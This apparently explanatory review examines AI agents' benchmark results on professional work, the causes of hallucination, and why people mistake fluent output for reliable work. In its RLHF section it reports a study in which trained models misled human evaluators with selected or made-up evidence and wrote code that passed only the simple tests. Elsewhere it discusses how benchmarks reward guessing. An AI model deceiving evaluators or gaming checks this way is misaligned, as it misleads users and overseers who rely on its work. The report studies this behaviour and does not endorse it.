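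Models that score 65% may be less than two thirds of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its own, whereas an Epoch designer drew a simple chart.

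The pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra mistook its own set-up error for a finding shows how hard such faults can be to notice. A missing answer might mean that the model being tested can't solve the problem, or only that it hit the limit on how much text it could generate. The count of missing answers could be accurate either way, so a reader would have to ask why the answers were missing and check the settings to find the mistake.

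Epoch sensibly decided to remove basic charts from the test now that the institute partly automates them. But if it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, scores on the remaining tasks will always understate how useful AI is to Epoch.

The six models that Hong tested in November also fell short, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. Eleven or so tasks from one research institute can't represent knowledge work in general, but the people who set the standard do this work themselves, which is true of few other tests.

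### Agents' Last Exam and AA-Briefcase

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. On its hardest tier, the average agent fully passed less than 1% of tasks in June 2026. OpenAI reported far higher scores for its own models, up to about 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures differ because the lower one is an average over many agents, covers only the hardest tier and counts only fully completed tasks.

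AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, gives each model a rubric score and an Elo rating. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 has the highest rubric score, 66.1%, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating, 1800 against 1785. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 have nearly the same rubric scores, 61.8% and 61.2%, but Opus leads by 189 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. Two pieces of work can therefore meet a list of requirements equally well and still differ a lot in overall quality, as Mazeika and colleagues found with design projects.

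### From simple errors to taste and judgement

Mollick thinks taste and judgement are now Fable 5.2's main weaknesses, based on several difficult jobs he gave it. For one, he asked it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

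Mollick stopped before the business could take any money, so the experiment shows that the model can plan a business but not that it can run one. The necessary infrastructure was not in place, and he suspected that a real attempt would take a person a few hours a week.

The reconstruction of Auden's literature course needed more than one correction. Fable 5.2's first attempt at a livelier version was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The model also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. He wasn't always sure whether the model or his own instructions had caused a problem.

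He is probably right about the direction of change. The corrupt files and half-finished videos of 2025 are much rarer in his examples, and a professor who knows what he wants can quickly correct poor taste in a model's work. But an agent on the Remote Labor Index gets no such feedback from the client.

### Why are scores for projects so much lower than for tasks?

Before July 2026, the top model on GDPval won or tied about 74% of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 4.2% of projects. The gap has narrowed since then but is still large.

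A newer benchmark, *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain this. Professionals wrote its 130 tasks in healthcare and finance, which would take a person about two working days on average. The requests are short, like those from a colleague, and the agent has to find what it needs in a folder of files. An automated grader checks the work against about 50 points, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance.

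| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A request of 337 words on average, usually with one file or none | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | About 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance brief with all the necessary files | A client would accept the work in place of the professional's | 41.3% |
| DAYJOB | A request of about 50 to 80 words, with 20 to 26 files on average | The work meets every point on the list | 24.7% |
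| Epoch AI's tests | About as much background as a new employee gets | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No model met the standard |

All-or-nothing acceptance has the largest measured effect. When Finley and colleagues also counted attempts that met at least 90% of the points, Opus 5.5's score rose to 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. About half of its failures were therefore near misses. Epoch's tests show the same contrast between partial and full success.

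An agent can do almost everything a task requires and still make a serious mistake. In one DAYJOB task, someone at a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop the first reports from going to a new client. A share price in South African cents has gone into the accounts as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. An agent could find this error but advise releasing the reports too early, and it would still score 95%.

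In the other half of the failures, errors came in clusters because the work had gone wrong in some basic way. Opus 5.5 missed more than a tenth of the points in roughly 40% of attempts. By comparison, an agent that met each of 50 points 97% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 50 in about 22% of attempts, close to the actual pass rate, but would almost never miss more than five.

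Missing context is a likely cause of such clusters. The request about the fund does not mention prices or currencies, and an agent that accepts the accounts as they are will get everything that depends on them wrong. Surge AI, which made the benchmark, has also built a version for tax work. In an example from its *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman called Anna asked whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her, as a good accountant would have without being asked, that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027.

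GPT-5's lower scores on shortened GDPval requests also fit this explanation, though no experiment has changed only the context in DAYJOB. But missing context can't explain much of the gap on the Remote Labor Index, because the freelancers who did the work supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers checked that nothing necessary was missing.

The kind of work matters more there. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to build a 3D model or edit a video and then judge how the result looks. According to Epoch AI's February article, METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent had to use a computer visually. By that estimate, an agent that could handle five hours of programming might manage as little as three minutes of visual computer use. The early agents' successes with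 logos, sound and reports are consistent with this, since they could produce these without much work of that kind.

Agents have since become much better at using computers. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. The previous model had scored 65.7% and taken almost twice as long. Anthropic's results suggest that better vision may also have helped Fable 5.2. It scored 73.4% for reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1, and its automation rate more than doubled, while its AA-Briefcase rubric score rose by less than five points. But good vision is evidently not enough, since GPT-6 Astra reads charts nearly as well, at 71.0%, and completes only half as many projects.

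The number of linked steps is probably not the main reason for agents' low scores on the Remote Labor Index, since success rates there were about the same for short and long projects. The number of steps may still matter, because project length was measured in human working time, which is only a rough guide to how many steps an agent needs. Finley and colleagues also describe agents that started from a wrong figure and then calculated everything else consistently, carrying the error through their work.

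Finally, the tests compare models with human work in different ways. GDPval's graders compare unlabelled deliverables and often disagree. A weaker deliverable sometimes wins on a grader's taste, which pulls scores towards the middle. On the Remote Labor Index, the professional's work is labelled as the reference. Most of it comes from samples that experienced freelancers chose to sell and researchers then screened for quality.

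The size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large. The Index counts the original freelancer's work as a success by definition. If a second freelancer given the same brief satisfied the graders 70% of the time, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be 59% of the human rate. Experts might also fail a rule like DAYJOB's. In the EuroExec test of executive decisions, the human experts' answers met 94.9% of the checklist points on average, so some of them would have failed if every point had been compulsory.

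## Why do models write equally well when they are wrong?

Language models learn from far more examples of how a report should read than of most of the facts in it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain), but nothing in their wording showed it. Researchers call a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently a hallucination.

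Developers first train a model to predict text, then score it on tests and adjust it to please human raters. Each of these steps can make a wrong answer sound as good as a right one.

### Common forms and rare facts

Models train on a huge number of business reports, which repeat the same kinds of headings, footnotes and cautious recommendations. A specific fact, such as the growth rate of coffee-machine sales in one country, may appear in a single table or nowhere. A model can learn from repetition that a sentence about growth needs a percentage, but no pattern in the text would let it work out that the correct figure is 2%.

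Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a theorem. (Kalai and most of his co-authors worked at OpenAI.) They begin with a job that is simpler than writing, which is telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this mixture, because it gives every piece of text a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers to the question. The theorem links the model's errors in writing to its mistakes in sorting:

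error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

In this formula, m is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly and V is the number of valid answers to the question. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the training text above the cutoff and the share of the model's own output above it. Training on text tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

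If the training text never mentions a person, a model has no information about their birthday and might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as false. It is wrong about all the true dates, which make up half the mixture, so m is 0.5. V is 2, because the correct date and "I don't know" both count as valid, and δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 99%, and a model that picks dates at random would indeed be wrong 364 times in 365. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text, which this stage of training rewards.

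Kalai and colleagues show that for facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, for example in an obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because every capital appears many times. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the observations in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of future observations will probably be new.

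How well a model writes also depends on how much text it has seen in that language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of each language's share of web text. A model may therefore write a report less well in Kinyarwanda than in English, and the weaker writing would give the reader a reason to be careful.

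The theorem applies only to a model that has learned to predict text, before developers train it further. It also doesn't mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Rarity can't explain every false fact either. Models have often invented titles of academic papers, even though real titles usually appear on many web pages. One explanation, suggested in the 2026 version of the argument, is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

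### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a student may gain points by guessing but gets none for leaving a question blank.

Suppose the growth rate in the coffee-machine report is a guess with a 25% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the guess is worth 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Guessing wins however small the chance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

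p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The 25% guess is now worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points, so the agent does better to leave the growth rate out and tell the client why. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and is still worth giving.

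Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark answers as simply right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Tests of professional work probably also encourage models to guess rather than admit a gap. DAYJOB requires an attempt to meet every point on a list, so a report that admits a gap would presumably fail just as one with a wrong number would. A GDPval grader who compares two reports without checking the sources may well prefer the one with no gap.

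Results from two of OpenAI's smaller models show this effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test had come from declining to answer.

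Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four larger models in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice, then compared its answers and declined if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from their published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
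|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed between a third and slightly over two thirds of the errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

Stating the penalty in the question helped, and the models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer nothing. A score below zero means that a model got fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer right at the 3-point penalty, or fewer than 90% at the 9-point penalty. The models were therefore overconfident even when given a good reason for caution.

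These experiments show that guessing raises a model's score, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the way developers score them. OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A developer can also accept a lower place in the rankings, as GPT-5-mini's results suggest. The right penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose, because the harm depends on how the answer is used. A made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and few chatbot users will say how sure they want the model to be before it answers.

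### Training on approval

Developers also train models on human judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This would make the model more accurate if the raters reliably spotted errors, but if they sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is convincing, training will also reward whatever made it convincing, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

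Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They took two small models, one for answering questions about long passages and one for programming, and compared each model's work before and after RLHF. On the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version on ratings of such arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

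They then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the reading answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

After RLHF, people approved of the answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points on reading and 14 on programming, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

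- On reading, with the model trained on ratings of arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.
- On reading, with the model trained on general preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.
- On programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The trained reading models supported wrong answers with selected or made-up evidence and consistent arguments. The programming model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but it still failed the more demanding tests.

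This was a single experiment from 2024, on models far smaller than those offices use now, and the evaluators had little time. It is good evidence that approval training can make errors more persuasive, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a current model, or how evaluators would have done with an hour and the source files.

Approval training also removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both findings can be true if raters recognise well-known falsehoods but miss wrong details in a passage they have three minutes to read. Reinforcement learning may also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4's probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

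### Style and substance in two legal tests

Law is useful for comparing form with substance because examiners can mark a judgment's language separately from its legal content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates but, unlike them, could search a collection of statutes and earlier rulings. In the written part, the models had to decide a case and justify the decision.

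The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet 7 out of 10 for language, and gave Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 3. All three scored 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Their totals were 37, 30 and 8 out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4.1's judgment relied on irrelevant rulings and addressed a problem that was not in the case. One examiner said it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the jury admitted that the judgments had at first seemed legally sound. Karp and colleagues also used GPT-4o as an automated grader, and it gave each model 28 out of 30 for the legal provisions.

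The exam had only one written case and the models are now old, so the results don't show how a current model would do. The language marks weren't perfect either, because the examiners found the legal vocabulary imprecise. But the exam is still a clear example of how a model can write acceptable legal Polish and get no marks for the law.

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues published a much larger test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which put 1,042 questions to 15 models without web access. On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. The other 737 questions required written answers. Automated graders gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for relevance (how directly it addressed the question) and one for correctness (how well it agreed with an expert's answer).

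The models' average scores for relevance were between 0.73 and 0.82, but none scored above 0.451 for correctness. Over all 11,055 answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.08, so an answer's relevance was almost no guide to its correctness. Across the 15 models, the correlation was −0.46, so models with more relevant answers tended to have less correct ones. With so few models, this second correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

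Relevance is only one part of surface quality, and nearly all the relevance scores were high, which makes a strong correlation with anything less likely. Length, another surface feature, had a weak positive correlation with correctness (0.21 across answers). Part of that may be due to the scoring, which gives a long answer more chances to match the expert's.

The correctness scores are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute measures, so a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of answers were right. When legal experts reviewed a sample marked by a second automated grader, they judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the grader had put the share at 8.8%. But the experts and the grader ranked the models in much the same order.

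The pattern of mistakes fits the argument about rare facts. The models scored 0.51 on explaining the difference between two legal concepts, but only 0.28 on whether a particular rule existed and 0.24 on which judge had decided a case. Legal concepts come up in many textbooks and rulings, whereas the name of the judge in one case may appear only a few times. Some of the rulings were also newer than the models' training text, so the models could not have learned those answers from it, though they could have responded "I don't know".

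### Which errors remain in newer models?

Newer models can look up sources, decline to answer and express doubt, and they make fewer factual errors than older ones. The gap between models is now wide in the Colombian test, where the automated grader found that GPT-5.4 cited the right legal rule 90.3% of the time even without the web, while the weakest model did so 23.1% of the time. (The grader was also GPT-5.4, but relative to the experts' marks, it scored its own answers more harshly than other models' answers.) Reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that models have also become better at judging their own chances of success. The SimpleQA results from February 2026, with 28% to 47% of answers wrong, are a poor guide to how often a current model makes a mistake in an office report, because the questions were unusually obscure and the models have since been replaced.

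Looking things up helps most with rare facts, which models otherwise get wrong most often. When the web has no answer, searching doesn't help, and a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing. A model can also misread what it finds, as the Polish models did when they applied the wrong statutes despite having access to the statutes.

Misused sources may be a bigger problem than invented ones. In the Colombian test, only 1.6% of the citations that the grader checked referred to rules that don't exist, the kind of chatbot error that lawyers have become notorious for including in court papers. Another 45.2% referred to a real rule that did not support the claim. A reader who only checked that each rule existed would have missed about 97% of the faulty citations.

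Well-written drafts can also contain wrong calculations and missing steps. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) lists four recurring faults in bankers' AI drafts: claims without a source, totals that don't match the figures behind them, skipped steps and unsupported additions. The list reflects one practitioner's experience and gives no error rates, but the outcome of some DAYJOB tasks depends on similar faults, such as the share price recorded in the wrong unit.

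A model that checks its own work will catch some of these errors. Comparing two of its answers works when the model is guessing, because two guesses often differ, but fails when it makes the same mistake twice. Claude Opus 4.5 still answered 20% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly after this check. Asking a different model may not help much, since models share many of their mistakes. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the best model alone.

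Models can also be surprisingly poor at recognising errors in text they could have written correctly. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language company RWS, asked models whether sentences in the 30 languages were grammatical. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and the models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. The score exaggerates the weakness, because the linguists had kept the sentences that models found hardest. The result does not contradict the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, in which sorting statements is easier than writing them. The theorem's sorting uses the model's internal probabilities on errors picked at random, while this test used the model's stated verdicts on errors that experts had chosen to be difficult.

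A model's expressions of doubt are useful only if they apply to the claims that are likely to be wrong. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, have to state their confidence, and in mid-2025 most of them had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating such figures as hallucination rates. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would still hallucinate every time.

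Some mistakes don't involve a doubtful fact. In the coffee-machine report, an agent could cite the right trade table, warn that forecasts for the new market are uncertain, and still copy 12% from the wrong row.

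## Why do people mistake fluent output for reliable work?

When people do the work, polish is a good sign that it is reliable. An analyst who lines up the columns and labels every chart has probably checked the figures too, since both take skill and patience. A novice's essay usually reads like a novice's work, as Koch points out in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. A manager with no time to redo an analysis can therefore learn something about its quality from its appearance. Judging by appearance fails with language models, which write equally well when they are wrong.

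### How much polish tells a reader

Suppose that 80% of the market analyses a manager receives from people are sound. The sound ones are polished 90% of the time and the unsound ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 reports, 72 are sound and polished, and 4 are unsound but polished. The chance that a polished report is sound is therefore

72 / (72 + 4) ≈ 95%

Of the 24 reports without polish, only 8 are sound, so the manager is right to be suspicious of a sloppy one.

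Now suppose that 80% of a model's reports are also sound, but 98% of them are polished, whether or not they are sound. A polished report is then no more likely to be sound than any other, so the chance stays at 80%. A manager who judges the model's polished reports as if a person had written them expects about 5% to be faulty, but 20% are.

Better models produce fewer faulty reports, but the manager will still underestimate how many are faulty if he treats polish as evidence that a report is sound. Polish multiplies the odds that a report is sound by the share of sound reports that are polished divided by the share of faulty reports that are polished. For the human reports this ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 18:1. For the model's reports it is 1, so polish leaves the odds unchanged. If the manager knows that a newer model's reports are sound 90% of the time but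 still counts polish as extra evidence, he raises the odds from 9:1 to about 40:1. He then expects 2.4% of the reports to be faulty, but 10% are, which is still about four times as many.

All these rates are made up, and the human ones may be changing. If weak analysts use a chatbot to tidy up their drafts, so that 70% of unsound human reports are polished, then knowing that a report is polished raises the chance that it is sound only from 80% to 84%. Employers face a similar problem with job applications.

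Judging a model's work by its polish, as people do with human work, can also make them trust it too little. GPT-5 lost many of its GDPval comparisons because of formatting errors, although it was more accurate than the competing model whose output looked better. A manager using the figures above would give a messy report a one in three chance of being sound, even if it gave the correct figure of 2% on page six.

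People do judge more than fluency when they can. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a text and its translation side by side. Some saw a version that a model had written to be easy to read, and others saw one that the researchers had revised to keep more of the original's content. The revised version was more faithful for both simple stories and difficult literary and philosophical prose, but people rated it higher only for the simple stories. Ratings for the difficult prose didn't reliably differ. Seeing the source didn't help much when it was hard to understand, but readers didn't prefer the smoother version of those texts either.

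Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) also provides some evidence from everyday use. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, about 12% of which produced an artifact, such as a document or a program. In these conversations, users gave more detailed instructions and were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format than in the others. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

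One possible reason is that work that looks finished doesn't seem to need questioning. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) similarly argues that fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people, especially novices, to check. But as Anthropic acknowledges, users may have checked the work outside the chat, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague, and factual accuracy matters less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page. The differences are also small, so the evidence only weakly supports the idea that polish discourages checking.

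### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 Americans could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others judged answers from a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Most participants lacked expert knowledge and had to rely on the model's explanation.

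The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. For both people and models, they measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities gave 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 59% to 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

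In a second experiment, the models explained the same answers at three levels of certainty and three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a reliable difference. In the coffee-machine report, a page of reasons for the 12% growth rate could make the figure more convincing without making it more likely to be true.

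Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. That low success rate alone would have made people who expected a normal one seem overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for the finding that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because that measure doesn't depend on people's overall confidence.

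### From one success to the next task

People also have to decide which tasks to give a model, usually after seeing it do a few. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of the work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. A better model raises t, but people choose h based partly on what they have seen of the model.

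For example, suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns that the first model can do only arithmetic, asks it nothing else and gets no wrong answers. The user then sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong, so the second model does worse in use even though it can do more.

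The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on 79 types of task, from law to logic puzzles, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones, with BERT predicting a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate and a 32% chance that a right one would.

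Some correct answers misled people about what else a model could do. After Meta's Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question about saving, people were more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in another that was almost identical.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched what the models could do. The score for each question was

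y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

In this formula, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is how likely the person thinks a correct answer is, and α is the weight on misplaced trust. A person with α = 1 uses the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, while a person with α = 99 uses it only above 99%.

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the lower threshold (0.569) but the worst at the higher one (0.379), where Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best (0.392). This happened because, when α is so large, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Alpaca, but people were slightly more likely to trust it on the questions it got wrong.

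The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer from an unnamed model, so nobody in the study was deciding whether to use GPT-4. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that stronger models do worse when the stakes are high. It may be more important that the scores imply people gave both models' wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

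Generalising in this way makes sense with people, because someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lowered their opinion of a system more after an error on an easy task than on a hard one. But AI has what researchers call a jagged frontier, meaning that it can do some tasks but not others that seem equally hard to people. An agent that writes an excellent summary of the coffee-machine market may still misread a simple table.

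### Overrating the model and overrating oneself

People who use a model also have to judge the work they produce with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test and had them consult GPT-4o at least once on each. On average, they solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, people without AI had averaged 9.5 on the same problems. The journal version is titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, and many people have taken it to mean that AI causes overconfidence.

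The second experiment, with 452 people, does not support that reading. Half worked without AI, and all were promised a bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI users solved more problems than non-users and overrated themselves by the same amount. They were also about as good at telling which of their answers were right (AI users scored 62% and non-users 61% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used).

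AI did change who was overconfident. Normally the people who do worst on such a test overrate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. According to the researchers' statistical model, this pattern disappeared among AI users. This may be because GPT-4o brought most people to a similar score; 59% of participants in the first experiment said they had relied heavily on its answers.

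Overestimating a score achieved with AI is different from overestimating one's own ability. *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) describes people who take work they did with a model as proof that they could have done it alone. People can make this mistake even when the work is flawless, as when someone sends a perfect letter in a language they can't speak. Kim, Yu and Yi suggest that it happens because the model writes fluently, its working is hidden, and a long exchange makes it hard to tell who contributed what, but they ran no experiment to test this.

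In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants greatly overrated GPT-4o but gained no confidence in their own unaided ability. They thought it would have solved about 17.7 problems alone, when it averaged 13.7. They estimated that they could solve 11.6 problems without it, both before and after using it. The session lasted about 40 minutes, so it can't show the effect of years of use.

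Other experiments had different results. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people at European universities studied an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Those with a chatbot that gave hints made the largest gains. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) studied non-native speakers using new slang. An AI rewrite of their text made them more confident but didn't reliably improve how native speakers rated their communication. An AI explanation of the slang improved both their confidence and their ratings.

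The largest of these studies, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), found no such effect. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test marked out of six. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 points on average and those who had used ordinary AI assistance by 0.5, with no reliable difference between the groups. Whether people overrate their own ability therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much of it they still do. The evidence that people overrate the model is more consistent.

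### Automation bias and anthropomorphism

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine. Koch describes an experiment in which simply knowing that advice came from AI led people to rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had. Someone with this bias might accept a number from a badly formatted printout. Polished writing can also mislead readers who don't know who or what wrote it. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the workers who rated short written answers did not know that AI had written the answers, so deference to a machine could not explain any errors they overlooked.

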